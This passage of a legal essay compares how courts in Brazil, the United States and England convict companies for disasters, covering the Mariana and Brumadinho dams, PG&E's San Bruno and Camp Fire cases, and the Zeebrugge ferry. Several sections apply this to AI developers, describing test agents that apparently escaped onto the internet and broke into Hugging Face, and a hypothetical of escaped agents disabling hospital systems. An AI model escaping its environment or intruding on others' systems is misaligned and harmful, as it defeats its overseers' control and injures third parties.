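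Organisational fault would have removed the question of whose job it was to share the report, but the prosecutors would still have had to show that sharing it would have saved the dam. A prosecutor in the Hugging Face case would face the same difficulty if the offence depended on causing the break-in. They would have to prove that it would not have happened if the team that saw agents on the internet in May had told the staff who handled the alert in June. An offence of running a dangerous operation without proper controls would not require this proof, because the crime would be complete before anything collapsed or escaped.

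### The appeal

A federal appeals court partly reversed the judgment on 3 September 2026. All three judges voted to convict Samarco and three former managers, according to RedeTV!'s *Justiça condena empresa e três ex-funcionários por tragédia de Mariana* (2026). Jornal de Brasília's *Justiça condena Samarco e três ex-gerentes por tragédia em Mariana (MG)* (2026) calls these the first criminal convictions over the disaster. Vale and BHP remain acquitted, according to Fonseca's *Samarco Convicted on Appeal Over the Mariana Dam Collapse* (2026).

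| Defendant | Role | Verdict in 2024 | Result of the 2026 appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samarco | Owned and ran the dam | Acquitted for lack of evidence | Convicted of pollution followed by death and of damaging conservation areas |
| Vale and BHP | Each owned half of Samarco | Acquitted because they had played no part | Acquittals upheld |
| VogBR | Certified the dam | Acquitted because nothing showed the certificate was false | Acquittal upheld |
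| Daviély Silva and Germano Lopes | Managers responsible for the dam | Acquitted for lack of evidence | Eight years and nine months in prison each |
| Wagner Alves | General manager of mine operations | Acquitted because he had played no part | About seven years and three months |

To convict anyone of causing this pollution, the judges must have accepted a causal link that Carvalho thought unproved. They differed from her most sharply over Alves, whom they sent to prison even though she had found it proved that he did not contribute.

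The appeal shows that a company can be convicted over a large and complicated disaster, but not that this can happen without a human offender. The only company the court convicted was Samarco, whose managers it also convicted. Samarco says it always followed the law and never knew the dam might fail. The managers' lawyers have said they will appeal. If a higher court restores the managers' acquittals because the evidence of causation is too weak, it may overturn Samarco's conviction too.

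### The Brumadinho prosecution

Vale's own dam at Brumadinho collapsed on 25 January 2019, releasing more than nine million cubic metres of waste. The prosecution covers 272 deaths. In 2020 state prosecutors charged Vale, the German certification company TÜV SÜD and 16 people. According to Itabira Online, eleven of the 16 had ties to Vale and five to TÜV SÜD. The charges against the 16 include intentional homicide. The companies face only environmental charges, as Brazilian law requires.

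The stability certificate matters much more in the Brumadinho case than in the Mariana one. Mine owners had to have their dams certified as stable, and the mining regulator relied on those declarations. State prosecutors allege that staff at Vale and TÜV SÜD knew the dam's safety factor, the ratio of its strength to the load on it, was about 1.09, when experts advising Vale had recommended at least 1.3. They say another firm, Tractebel, refused to certify the dam in 2018, and that TÜV SÜD signed because it wanted to keep Vale's business. Vale and TÜV SÜD deny criminal wrongdoing.

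The federal comptroller's office (CGU), which investigates corruption by companies, brought a similar accusation outside the criminal courts. CGU's *Relatório Final* accuses Vale of sending regulators fraudulent information about the dam's stability. CGU (2022) also accuses Vale of using another company to conceal its real interests, and TÜV SÜD of obstructing inspectors and supporting the unlawful acts.

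If the prosecutors are right, the firm that issued the Brumadinho certificate and the firm that received it both doubted it, and the regulator did not know of their doubts. At Mariana, by Carvalho's account, the certifier believed its certificate because Samarco had kept the worrying report from it. Brumadinho may be the easier case for a rule that depends on finding human conduct, since an engineer who signs a statement they know to be false has done something specific.

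Proving what senior people did is harder. Fernandes, Nogueira and Silva (2025), in *Catástrofes tecno-ecológicas*, argue that Vale can be criminally liable, but concede that its strict division of work makes it hard to tell who caused the damage or what any one person could have done to prevent it. In 2024 an appeals court dropped Vale's former president, Fabio Schvartsman, from the case, accepting that no act or omission of his could be tied to the collapse. Brazil's courts had earlier dropped the president of Petrobras from a criminal case for much the same reason.

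The prosecution has also moved slowly, and almost eight years after the collapse the trial has not produced a verdict. The courts first argued about whether the case belonged in the state or the federal system, a dispute that reached the Supreme Court (STF, 2022). It moved to the federal courts in 2023, and federal prosecutors adopted the charges, according to a timeline by MAB (2025), a movement of people affected by dams. Trial hearings began on 23 February 2026, and the court wants to examine matters including technical responsibilities and management decisions, according to Rondônia Dinâmica's *Justiça inicia audiências sobre rompimento de barragem em Brumadinho* (2026). In June the Superior Court of Justice took up requests that could have voided the prosecution, Costa (2026) reported in *Brumadinho*. On 1 December, Nascimento (2026) wrote in *Engenheiros que atestaram estabilidade de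 barragem da Vale em Brumadinho serão ouvidos* that the engineers who certified the dam would give evidence in Munich, where TÜV SÜD is based.

### Settlements, fines and punishment

The civil payments are enormous beside the criminal penalty.

| Payment | Amount in reais | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Mariana settlement, 2024 | 170 billion (about 30 billion dollars), including 38 billion already spent | Samarco, Vale and BHP |
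| Brumadinho settlement, 2021 | 37.7 billion (about 7 billion dollars) | Vale |
| Comptroller's fine over Brumadinho, 2022 | 86 million | Vale |
| Criminal fine over Mariana, 2026 | About 6 million, plus 1 million for an environmental fund | Samarco |

TRF6's *Acordo de Cooperação Técnica* (2025) records that the companies signed the Mariana settlement on 25 October 2024 and that the Supreme Court approved it on 6 November, eight days before Carvalho acquitted them. BHP may have to pay more, because in November 2025 the High Court in London found that it had known of the dam's risks and failed to act. Correio Braziliense (2025) puts the number of claimants at 240,000 and the possible compensation at up to 230 billion reais before deductions. Vale has agreed to share the cost. A civil court was thus able to hold a shareholder responsible for a disaster in which a criminal court had found it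 played no part.

If punishment is meant to make carelessness expensive, the settlements did far more than the criminal court. Samarco's fine is less than one twenty-thousandth of the Mariana settlement. The court also banned the company from public contracts for ten years, but this may cost Samarco little because it sells most of its iron ore to steelmakers abroad. Some civil claims also resemble punishment in how they set the amount. Prosecutors and public defenders once asked for 100 billion reais in collective damages over Mariana, which Itabira Online's *Desastre ambiental e social na Barragem do Fundão completa 8 anos* equates to 20 per cent of Vale's and BHP's net profit over three years.

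Most of the settlement money, however, pays for repairing damage, which does not necessarily punish the company that caused it. Payment can also remain in dispute for years. In July 2026 Brazil's prosecutor-general asked the Supreme Court to overturn rulings that required Vale to keep paying aid to people affected by Brumadinho (Brasil de Fato's *Julgamento no STF pode acabar com o auxílio aos atingidos pelo rompimento* (2026)).

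Some of the bereaved did not accept money as a substitute for a verdict. Ana Paula Alexandre, whose husband died at Mariana, told reporters after the appeal that she had always wanted to see the criminals convicted. Carvalho took the opposite view, writing that a conviction reached amid so much uncertainty could not honour the dead, and that investigators of a catastrophe should concentrate on its technical causes so that it never happens again.

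Vale was already a defendant over Mariana when its dam at Brumadinho failed in 2019, so it is hard to argue that the proceedings up to then had scared the company into making its dams safe. One repetition doesn't prove that the threat of prosecution has no effect, though, and a conviction in 2017 might have had more effect than a charge that was still pending in 2019.

### Dam certifiers and evaluators of AI models

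An AI developer may hire an outside organisation to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, much as Samarco hired VogBR. Both kinds of evaluator depend on what the client shows them. Loures emailed Samarco in June 2015 to ask for any new documents, but did not receive the designer's reports on the cracks. Using the traditional method, he calculated a safety factor of 1.68, above the required 1.50, but only the other method could have revealed the danger. METR's investigators at OpenAI could not assess the earlier training incidents, which were outside their remit.

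A certificate also goes out of date. Samarco kept raising the dam after the July inspection, and according to one later analysis, the critical height was four metres above the level Loures had seen. A developer can change a model just as significantly after an evaluation by giving it new tools, internet access or weaker filters.

An evaluator can know too little even about its own organisation's work. Other VogBR staff, working on a plan to make the dam taller, had told Samarco that it needed a study of whether the waste could liquefy. Carvalho refused to count those warnings against the certificate, because they concerned a different project and nothing connected them to Loures. The American collective knowledge doctrine might have combined what Loures and the other staff knew.

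Brazilian law makes it a crime to submit a false or misleading environmental report, even through negligence, and a deliberate offence carries three to six years in prison. Prosecutors can therefore charge a certifier without having to prove that its report caused a dam collapse. The offence covers only environmental reports, so it would not apply to an organisation that knowingly passed a dangerous AI model.

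## Pacific Gas and Electric: an American company guilty of manslaughter with no employee charged

The Brazilian court that convicted Samarco also sentenced three of its managers to prison. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the largest utility in California, has been convicted of crimes connected to two disasters, but prosecutors charged no employees over either. In 2016 a federal jury convicted the company of breaking pipeline safety rules before a fatal gas explosion. In 2020 it pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter after one of its power lines started a wildfire.

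### The San Bruno explosion

On the evening of 9 September 2010, a PG&E gas pipeline exploded beneath a residential district of San Bruno, near San Francisco, killing eight people and destroying 38 homes. The pipe dated from the 1950s and had a bad weld along an internal seam. GBH's *Utility Giant PG&E Convicted of Violating Gas Pipeline Safety Laws* (2016) reported that, according to PG&E's records, the weld did not exist.

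PG&E had acquired many of its older pipelines from other companies and never catalogued their parts. Where it had no record of a pipe, it used an "assumed value". It also chose the cheapest method of inspecting old pipes, which could not detect flaws of this kind. Michael Ramsey, the district attorney who investigated the later wildfire, summarised this trial evidence in a public report. The consumer group TURN attached the report to a filing with the state regulator, *Comments of The Utility Reform Network on the Request for Safety Certification* (2020).

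Nobody at PG&E seems to have known about the weld. Prosecutors argued that the company knew its records were unreliable and carried on anyway. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *PG&E Ordered To Develop Compliance And Ethics Program*, PG&E wilfully left inaccurate records uncorrected between 2007 and 2010, and failed to treat pipes as high-risk after their gas pressure had risen too high. During the NTSB's investigation, it also handed over a version of its policy on manufacturing defects, then tried to withdraw it, claiming it was an unapproved draft. The jury found this to be a corrupt attempt to influence the investigation.

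Insurance Journal (2016) reported that the jurors deliberated for seven days and convicted PG&E of obstruction and five of eleven pipeline offences. None of the charges was for homicide. Judge Thelton Henderson imposed the maximum fine of $3 million and five years' probation under an outside monitor. PG&E also had to advertise its crimes in newspapers and on television, and do 10,000 hours of community service, 2,000 of them by senior employees.

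State senator Jerry Hill told KQED (2016) that he was most troubled that nothing would happen to the individuals who had diverted money from safety.

### New York Central and the Bank of New England

The Supreme Court made such convictions possible in 1909, in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States*. The railway had paid sugar shippers illegal rebates on its published freight rates, and argued that a fine would punish innocent shareholders. The Court, as quoted by Coblentz Law, saw no good reason why companies should not be "charged with the knowledge and purposes of their agents", the people who act for them. A jury had also convicted the assistant traffic manager, so the justices did not have to decide whether a company could be guilty on its own.

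The First Circuit considered that question in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). Banks had to report any cash transaction above 10,000 dollars within fifteen days. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer named James McDonough went to one branch in Boston, handed a teller several cheques, each for less than 10,000 dollars, and left with more than 10,000 dollars in cash. The bank reported none of the withdrawals until May 1985, after a grand jury had subpoenaed it. The trial jury convicted the bank on all 31 counts that reached it, but acquitted McDonough and the two head tellers accused of helping the bank to break the law.

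The trial judge had told the jurors that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew in the course of their work. If employee A knew one part of the reporting requirement, B another and C a third, the bank knew all three. The bank objected that this let a jury convict it for poor internal communication. The appeals court replied that the instruction was "not only proper but necessary" because large companies divide knowledge into compartments.

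But the offence also required wilfulness, and the judge did not tell the jurors to add up employees' wilfulness as they could their knowledge. She said they could find either that one employee had wilfully failed to file a report or that the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties. As evidence of the first, a teller testified that head teller Patricia Murphy had once known a withdrawal was reportable and chosen not to report it because McDonough was "a good customer". As evidence of the second, staff had suspected that McDonough was a bookmaker, but nobody had asked whether his withdrawals needed reporting.

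Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026), in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics*, conclude that the court really relied on Murphy, so that the leading case on collective knowledge was an ordinary case of vicarious liability. They work for the law firm Covington & Burling and welcome limits on the doctrine. Their reading is plausible, but they leave out that the jury had acquitted Murphy and that the evidence about her concerned only one of the 31 withdrawals. They also leave out the court's statement that the staff's failure to ask questions could itself amount to flagrant indifference, which comes close to organisational fault.

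### What the San Bruno jury had to find

Prosecutors had told the grand jury, which decides whether to bring charges, that PG&E could break the law wilfully through the actions of all its employees. PG&E asked Judge Henderson to dismiss the charges, arguing that no court had ever established intent by combining the states of mind of different employees. He refused in December 2015. In his view, the prosecutors had asked whether employees between them knew of a legal duty and disregarded it, and had not asked anyone to add up innocent pieces of information.

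Henderson relied on old cases about haulage firms that let drivers break safety rules. Nyquist and colleagues point out that those cases are narrow. Each involved a specific duty that regulations placed on the company, and the courts read "wilful" loosely enough to include plain indifference.

At the trial, Henderson gave the jury a stricter test, under which PG&E had acted wilfully only if a particular employee had. Solow, in *What Does A Corporation Have to “Know” To Be Criminally Prosecuted?*, described the verdict as a conviction for collective knowledge. That is hard to accept, because under the final instruction the jurors must have believed that at least one employee had wilfully broken the rules.

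This is level 3 of the individual requirement, because that employee could stay unnamed. Prosecutors would have found a charge against one person much harder to prove, because they would have had to separate that person's part from years of failures in record-keeping, inspection and budgeting.

### The Camp Fire

Early on 8 November 2018, an iron hook broke in high wind on a PG&E transmission tower in Butte County, in northern California. The live wire it had held up swung against the steel tower and showered molten metal onto the brush below. Within hours, the resulting fire had destroyed most of Paradise, a town of about 26,000 people. The indictment listed 84 dead and about 18,800 buildings burned.

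The power line had gone into service by 1921, and the hook was probably as old. PG&E bought the line in 1930 and had no record of who made the hook or from what metal. The hook had rubbed against the plate it hung from for almost a century, until it wore through. Ramsey believed the wear had been visible for at least 50 years.

Staff inspected the line from the ground every five years, flew past it in the other years and never routinely climbed its towers. On PG&E's largest lines, they climbed the most important towers every three years. Ramsey's report attributes the difference to the statistics PG&E used to set priorities, which counted power cuts and the customers they affected. The old line had one dedicated customer, a power station, so its failure would barely have affected those statistics.

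Various people at PG&E knew something that bore on the danger:

| When | Who | What they knew | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | A line crew and PG&E's laboratory | Hooks from another stretch of the same original line had grooves worn into them | The laboratory tested their strength |
| 2010 | A committee reviewing a consultants' study | Much of the network was very old and needed closer inspection | PG&E did not adopt the advice, and members could not recall why |
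| 2011 | An engineer, from photographs of a different line | A hook was cutting into its plate | He recommended a new plate |
| 2013 | Risk managers | Drought had raised the danger of fire, and this canyon was a high-risk area | Nobody checked the hooks there |
| June 2018 | The laboratory | Plates on a third line would last 97 to 100 years | The report did not circulate |

Repair planners relied on patrol reports. The patrol staff said they could not judge a hook's condition from the ground or a moving helicopter, so they reported no worn hooks, and the planners scheduled no replacements. One division looked after the towers and another the wires, and each assumed the other was responsible for the hooks.

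### Why Ramsey charged only the company

A special grand jury heard nearly 100 witnesses over about a year. Ramsey's office repeatedly discussed charging individuals and decided that it lacked the evidence. Scores of employees should have been able to see the wear over 50 years, but none had recorded it, so Ramsey thought it impossible to prove that any one of them was negligent. Committees had made the important decisions, some of them decades earlier, and nobody could show that a manager in 1995 had foreseen a catastrophic fire more than 20 years later.

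California law also holds a company officer guilty of negligent homicide only if he or she took part in the failure or knew about it.

The company "as an entity", Ramsey then wrote, "is tasked with that knowledge and reckless behavior", a step that sets this case apart. The indictment accused PG&E of recklessly causing a fire and of involuntary manslaughter, which requires criminal negligence. Criminal negligence is conduct so far from that of a careful person that it shows disregard for human life. On his account, the company was guilty even though no individual could be proved guilty. Perhaps no individual was guilty at all, which would make this a level 4 case.

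His method also extends collective knowledge over a much longer period than in the Bank of New England case, where the jurors added together what people at one bank knew during the same fourteen months. Ramsey combined a laboratory report from 1987, an email from 2011 and a drought warning from 2013, although some of the people who had the early knowledge must have left long before the hook broke. A defence lawyer could have argued that a company does not automatically know what its former employees knew. Prosecutors could have replied that PG&E still had the 1987 report in its files, and that a company that keeps a line for 88 years can't disclaim what earlier staff learned about it.

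No court ruled on the legal theory behind the charges, because PG&E pleaded guilty. The plea shows that a prosecutor can bring a manslaughter case against a company without charging any employee, and that a large company may prefer not to fight it, but it does not bind judges in later cases. PG&E was also trying to leave bankruptcy at the time, which gave it reasons to plead guilty that had little to do with the strength of the theory.

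### The sentences and their effect

In June 2020 PG&E's chief executive, Bill Johnson, entered the company's guilty pleas one death at a time, which took more than 28 minutes, Hawaiʻi Public Radio reported. The judge fined PG&E 3.5 million dollars, and it paid another 500,000 towards the investigation. Its bankruptcy settlements over this and other fires came to 25.5 billion dollars, according to KQED, including 13.5 billion for victims.

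The court had few other options. It could not jail a company, and PG&E had indicated that it would refuse probation. Ramsey advised against ordering compensation immediately because a company, unlike an individual, can escape such an order through bankruptcy.

When the hook broke, PG&E was less than two years into its federal probation for San Bruno, which required it to commit no more crimes. Ramsey concluded that the 2016 convictions had "changed nothing" on the electricity side of the business. The monitor had been assigned to gas pipelines. The probation did give a judge lasting control over the company. In 2020 William Alsup, who had taken over the case, ordered PG&E to improve its tree clearing and tower inspections after finding that it had "cheated on maintenance" to pay for dividends, bonuses and political contributions. Neither fine could have achieved as much. But Alsup acted only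 after the deaths, and his power came from a conviction for a different disaster.

Hill predicted in 2016 that a verdict against the company alone would not deter anyone. The Camp Fire is some evidence that he was right, although many of the decisions behind it came before that verdict. Prosecuting the decision-makers, as he proposed, would have required evidence that Ramsey could not find.

### Where courts stop adding

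In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), a civil case about false claims for government money, the D.C. Circuit rejected the collective knowledge instruction. The company had advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on recycling radioactive materials under contracts that restricted conflicts of interest (Gibson Dunn, 2010). The government argued that the company had such conflicts and had claimed payment anyway.

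The judges objected that the instruction allowed the government to prove guilt by piecing together "scraps" of innocent knowledge from officials who might never have met. For example, one official could know about a business relationship while another certified that no conflict existed, and neither would be lying. English judges resist the doctrine for much the same reason.

Other courts have refused to combine employees' intentions. In 1990 a federal judge in Pennsylvania accepted that a company has the combined knowledge of its employees, but held that specific intent "cannot be aggregated similarly". In criminal cases, Massachusetts courts add up employees' knowledge but not their intention or recklessness. In 2022 one of those courts relied on combined knowledge to allow a labour trafficking charge against a company.

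Nyquist and colleagues argue that adding up intention would make companies easier to convict than people for the same offence. But if courts don't add it up, a company could protect itself by keeping its staff ignorant. One appeals court warned that contractors would set up separate offices that only signed certificates. The D.C. Circuit therefore accepted that a corporate structure that prevented a company from learning the truth may prove deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard. Under this approach, the fault lies in how the company organized the flow of information.

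In December 2025 Todd Blanche, then the Justice Department's second-ranking official, and Matthew Galeotti, then head of its criminal division, said that prosecutors should generally pursue a company only when they also have enough evidence to charge an individual. Galeotti allowed for exceptions but did not want companies held liable for knowledge spread among their employees. This policy moves federal practice from level 3 towards level 2, but it does not bind state prosecutors such as Ramsey.

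### Three teams at an AI developer

OpenAI's staff saw different warning signs before the Hugging Face break-in. A simplified example shows the effect of combining them. Suppose one team knows that the filters against dangerous hacking are off. A second knows that agents can reach the internet from the test environment. A third knows that agents have strayed in earlier tests. Each team knows only its own fact and assumes the others have the rest under control. The test goes ahead, and the agents break into another company.

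| What the offence requires | Does the sum satisfy it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Yes | A careful company with all three facts would have stopped the test |
| Knowledge that the test was unsafe | Yes, where courts follow the Bank of New England case | The company is treated as knowing all three facts |
| Recklessness | Disputed | The company had the facts that made up the risk, but nobody had put them together and seen it |
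| Knowledge of the break-in | No | None of the three facts includes it |
| Intention to break in | No | No team had that purpose, and three pieces of information do not add up to one |

Prosecutors might not need to combine what the three teams knew to prove negligence, since failing to bring the teams together could itself be negligent. Massachusetts courts would refuse to combine that knowledge to prove recklessness, while Ramsey's approach would allow the charge. The prosecution's case would be stronger if managers had kept incident reports from the people who approved tests so that those people could say they hadn't known.

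The doctrine would work best with an offence like the bank's. Suppose a law required AI developers to report any escape by an agent within fifteen days. If one team knew that an agent had escaped and another knew that the law covered it, the company would know both facts. But if the offence also required wilfulness, prosecutors would still have to either find an employee who chose not to report or show that the company was flagrantly indifferent.

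### The missing human act

Collective knowledge supplies only a mental state. Somebody must still commit the forbidden act, or fail to do something the company had a duty to do, and American courts look for that conduct among employees. Diamantis opens his article with an 1895 remark that a company touches the public only "by the hands of" its agents and servants. In the bank's case, tellers paid out the cash and filed no report, and in PG&E's, staff did not inspect the hooks.

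How much this matters to an AI developer depends on how the offence defines the forbidden act. No PG&E employee broke the hook, but manslaughter requires only that a careless failure cause a death. If escaped agents shut down a hospital's computers and a patient died, California prosecutors could treat the agents much as Ramsey treated the hook, and cite the staff's restarting of the test as the human conduct. They would still have to show that the developer owed the patient a legal duty. PG&E's duty was written into a state law, in force from 2017, that required it to run its lines in a way that minimised the risk of catastrophic wildfire. They would also have to prove that the carelessness caused the death, as prosecutors had to in the Mariana dam case.

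Federal hacking law is much narrower, because its main offences punish the entry itself. No OpenAI employee is known to have entered Hugging Face's servers. Even if a court accepted the Bank of New England reasoning in full and combined what the three teams knew, it would have no known break-in by an employee to attach that knowledge to.

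## The Zeebrugge ferry disaster and English law on senior managers

Because PG&E pleaded guilty, no Californian court had to rule on whether a company can commit manslaughter when none of its employees has. English courts ruled in 1990 and again in 2000 that it could not. Parliament has since created several new ways to convict companies, but the only one that doesn't require a guilty individual applies only to deaths.

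### Open bow doors

On the evening of 6 March 1987, the car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge for Dover with its bow doors open. Seawater flooded the vehicle deck, and the ship capsized within minutes. The British government's page on the accident, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*, gives the death toll as 193.

The assistant bosun, whose job was to close the doors, was asleep in his cabin. The bosun was the last man on the vehicle deck and left the doors open because closing them was not one of his duties. The chief officer was supposed to make sure the doors were shut, but he was also supposed to be on the bridge when the ship sailed, and he went up before anyone had closed them. The captain could not see the doors from the bridge. Under the company's system he assumed the ship was ready unless somebody reported a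 problem, and nobody did.

Managers on shore had turned down captains' requests for a light on the bridge to show whether the doors were open, and no director had clear responsibility for safety. The public inquiry, led by Mr Justice Sheen, concluded that everyone in management shared the blame and that "the disease of sloppiness" had infected the company from top to bottom.

### Why the case against P&O collapsed

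The police investigated after an inquest jury returned a verdict of unlawful killing. In 1989 prosecutors charged seven people, from the assistant bosun up to director level, and the company, by then called P&O European Ferries (Dover). P&O argued that only a human being can commit homicide. Mr Justice Turner rejected this, establishing that an English company could stand trial for manslaughter.

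The trial ended in October 1990, when Turner told the jury that it had no evidence on which to convict the company or five of the seven individuals. The prosecution then dropped its case against the other two, who were crew members.

Turner held that P&O could be guilty only if a defendant senior enough to embody the company was also guilty. Under the law at the time, that person had to have ignored an "obvious and serious" risk or given it no thought. The risk had to be obvious to a prudent seafarer, since a layperson would know nothing about bow doors. Several of P&O's own captains testified that the danger had never occurred to them. Their evidence helped show that nobody at the company had thought about the risk, but it also suggested that it was not obvious. Witnesses from other shipping lines described precautions that P&O had not taken, but did not call its system dangerous.

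Turner also refused to add the defendants' failures together. In its 1996 report on involuntary manslaughter, the Law Commission doubted that adding them would have been enough to convict P&O. If experienced captains saw no obvious danger in the way P&O ran its ships, its poor organisation may not have been unusual in the industry, and a jury would have struggled to say how far the company had fallen below normal standards. P&O therefore had two defences, one based on the lack of a guilty senior person and the other on common practice in its industry. Later reforms have concentrated on the first defence.

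### The people who embody a company

Turner was applying the identification rule, which English judges had taken from a civil case of 1915 and introduced into criminal law in three cases in 1944. Lord Reid gave the leading explanation in *Tesco v Nattrass* (1972). A company must act through people, he said, but some of them do more than act on its behalf. Such a person "is acting as the company", and their guilty mind is the company's. The rule differs from vicarious corporate liability because the company itself has committed the offence.

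The judges in *Tesco* agreed that a shop manager was not such a person, but gave different accounts of who was. Lord Reid included the board, the managing director and perhaps other superior officers. Viscount Dilhorne required someone who actually controlled at least part of the company's operations and took no orders about them from anyone else in the company, a test that hardly any employee could meet. Lord Diplock looked to the people entrusted with the company's powers by its constitution. The legal scholar Glanville Williams complained that the rule in practice covered "a few men meeting, say, in London", even if the company operated across the world.

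Courts continued to read the rule narrowly. In 2018 the High Court refused to let the Serious Fraud Office revive charges against Barclays over money the bank had raised during the financial crisis. The bank's chief executive and finance director did not count as its directing mind for those deals, because the board had not given them full authority to act independently.

Small firms had no such protection. In 1994, OLL Ltd became the first English company convicted of manslaughter, after four teenagers drowned on a canoeing trip from its activity centre. Its managing director effectively was the company, so his conviction automatically made it guilty.

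Families bereaved by the Zeebrugge disaster told the Law Commission that the rule rewarded bad management. A board could build "an impenetrable defence" by making none of its members responsible for safety, because then no controlling mind would have failed in that duty.

### Why the judges would not add failures together

On 19 September 1997 a high-speed train from Swansea to London hit a freight train at Southall, killing seven people and injuring 151. The driver had missed two warning signals. The train had two devices designed to stop it from passing a red signal, but both were switched off, and the operator, Great Western Trains, had not put a second driver in the cab.

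Prosecutors charged the company with manslaughter by gross negligence, which means causing death through carelessness so serious that it deserves criminal punishment. The trial judge ruled that the company could be convicted only if a person who embodied it was guilty, which ended the manslaughter case. The Attorney General asked the Court of Appeal to settle the law for future cases, and it did so in *Attorney General's Reference No 2 of 1999* (2000).

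The Attorney General's barrister, Richard Lissack, had a good argument. The court agreed with him that prosecutors in a gross negligence case need not prove anything about the defendant's state of mind. He reasoned that if the offence requires no guilty mind, the court need not look for a person whose mind could count as the company's. The company owed its passengers a safe system for running trains, and he argued that the jury could ask whether it had grossly failed to provide one.

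The Court of Appeal answered that the identification rule attributes acts to a company as well as thoughts. A company can run a train badly, or fail to run it well, only through a person. The company was not guilty unless the gross negligence of "an identified individual" could be attributed to it. The judges also rejected Lissack's suggestion that the jury could infer that such a person existed without knowing who it was. This places the English rule at level 2 of the individual requirement, where prosecutors must identify the offender.

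His last suggestion was to combine several minor management failures into one gross failure. The judges refused, relying on Lord Justice Bingham's earlier ruling, in a challenge to the Zeebrugge inquest, that evidence against one defendant cannot strengthen the case against another. That rule is plainly fair to two human defendants. If one driver brakes late and another forgets to check his mirrors, neither becomes a dangerous driver because of the other's mistake. But the rule is a weaker reason for refusing to combine the failures of a company's employees, because the company is a single defendant.

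The court's better reason was that any change in the law should come from Parliament, because the question was one of disputed social policy and the Law Commission had already drafted a bill to make companies liable for management failure.

Great Western did plead guilty to exposing the public to risk, an offence under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, and was fined £1.5 million for what the judge called "a serious fault of senior management". Section 3 of that Act requires employers to protect people outside their workforce from risks created by their business, as far as is reasonably practicable. Because the duty falls on the employer itself, prosecutors need not identify a culprit or prove a guilty mind. English law therefore already had a level 4 offence, but a conviction for it did not establish that the company had killed anyone.

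### What Parliament changed

| Rule | Crimes covered | Whose wrongdoing prosecutors must prove | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification rule | Most crimes, but not manslaughter since 2008 | One of the company's very top people | 2 |
| Corporate manslaughter, in force from April 2008 | Deaths | The organisation's, with senior management playing a substantial part | 4 |
| Section 196, in force from December 2023 | Listed economic crimes | One senior manager | 2 in practice |
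| Section 199, in force from September 2025 | Listed frauds | Anyone acting for a large company | 3 |
| Section 250, in force from 29 June 2026 | All crimes | One senior manager | 2 in practice |

The two senior manager rules are at level 2 only in practice, because neither expressly requires prosecutors to name the offender. If any of three senior managers could have written an email, a court could in principle convict the company without knowing which one did. But if one of the three people is a junior analyst, prosecutors have to prove that the analyst did not write it.

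### Corporate manslaughter

The official notes to the *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007* explain that liability no longer depends on the guilt of one or more individuals. It depends on how the organisation runs its activities. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Corporate Manslaughter*, which guides prosecutors in England and Wales, lists what they must prove about a company:

- It owed the dead person a duty of care under the ordinary law of negligence, for example as an employer or a supplier of goods or services.
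- It breached that duty grossly, meaning that its conduct fell "far below what can reasonably be expected".
- The way senior management organised its activities was a substantial element in the breach.
- The breach caused the death, or contributed to it more than minimally.

Senior management means the people who play significant roles in deciding how to run the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities, or in running them. A regional manager can qualify if the region is large enough. Senior managers' failings need not be individually gross, because the jury assesses the organisation as a whole and can combine the failings of several people. It may also consider attitudes and accepted practices within the organisation that encouraged the breach. Only organisations can commit the offence, and the penalty is a fine, usually between £180,000 and £20 million. The court can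 also order the organisation to remedy its failings or publicise its conviction.

The Act would have made P&O much easier to convict. Prosecutors could have relied on the combined effect of the assistant bosun being asleep, the chief officer's conflicting duties, the rule that the captain could assume the ship was ready unless told otherwise, and the refusal to install a light showing whether the bow doors were closed. The last two were management decisions. Prosecutors would not have had to prove that the risk was obvious, although evidence that it was not would still have helped the defence. The Act also covers deaths on British-registered ships, so it would not have mattered that the ferry capsized off Belgium.

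The outcome under the Act is less certain for the varnish factory, where three workers each switched off one safeguard. The company is not guilty if only junior staff were at fault, so prosecutors would need to show that senior managers had contributed, perhaps by never giving workers a way to see which safeguards were on.

### A law for large companies that convicts small ones

The Crown Prosecution Service's *Prosecutions relating to Corporate Manslaughter* counts 40 prosecutions between 2011 and 2023, of which 29 ended in conviction. There were eight in 2015 and none in 2018 or 2019. Mick Holder, who campaigned for the law, reports in *Deadly oversight* (2024) that campaigners had projected about 45 a year from their analysis of earlier workplace deaths. He says prosecutors have used the law only against "business minnows". *Fines and prison sentences for health and safety manslaughter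 offences* (2022), by Bevan Brittan, a law firm that advises companies, likewise describes every company convicted up to then as relatively small.

Greenfeeds, a maker of pig feed, is typical. In 2016, two of its workers drowned in a tanker of feed. The company was fined £2 million in 2022, according to Kingsley Napley's *Corporate Manslaughter* (2026), and the judge found that it had "simply ignored" repeated warnings. Gillian Leivers, who owned the firm with her husband and ran the site day to day, was sentenced to 13 years in prison for manslaughter. A court could have convicted Greenfeeds under the old identification rule.

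The usual explanation is that senior managers of a small firm are close to the work, so their part in a death is easy to prove. The British Safety Council's *Is the corporate manslaughter regime now redundant* goes further and argues that the Act has only slightly widened the old rule. In a large firm, the directors may have approved a sensible policy that several layers of managers then failed to carry out. Prosecutors must trace the failure up through those layers to somebody senior, which is much the same task they failed at in the Zeebrugge case.

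But the figures do not prove that large companies escape punishment, because prosecutors can charge them under the 1974 Act instead, without having to prove anything about senior management. The British Safety Council counted more than 70 fines above £1 million in the three years after a new sentencing guideline for safety offences took effect in February 2016. The prosecutors' guidance suggests that in very small firms it may be fairer to charge the person responsible, and that a corporate charge better suits general management failings. Yet in a table of 25 cases up to April 2017, Northumbria University's *Corporate Manslaughter cases* records manslaughter charges against individuals in 13, though prosecutors did not always pursue them.

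### One guilty senior manager

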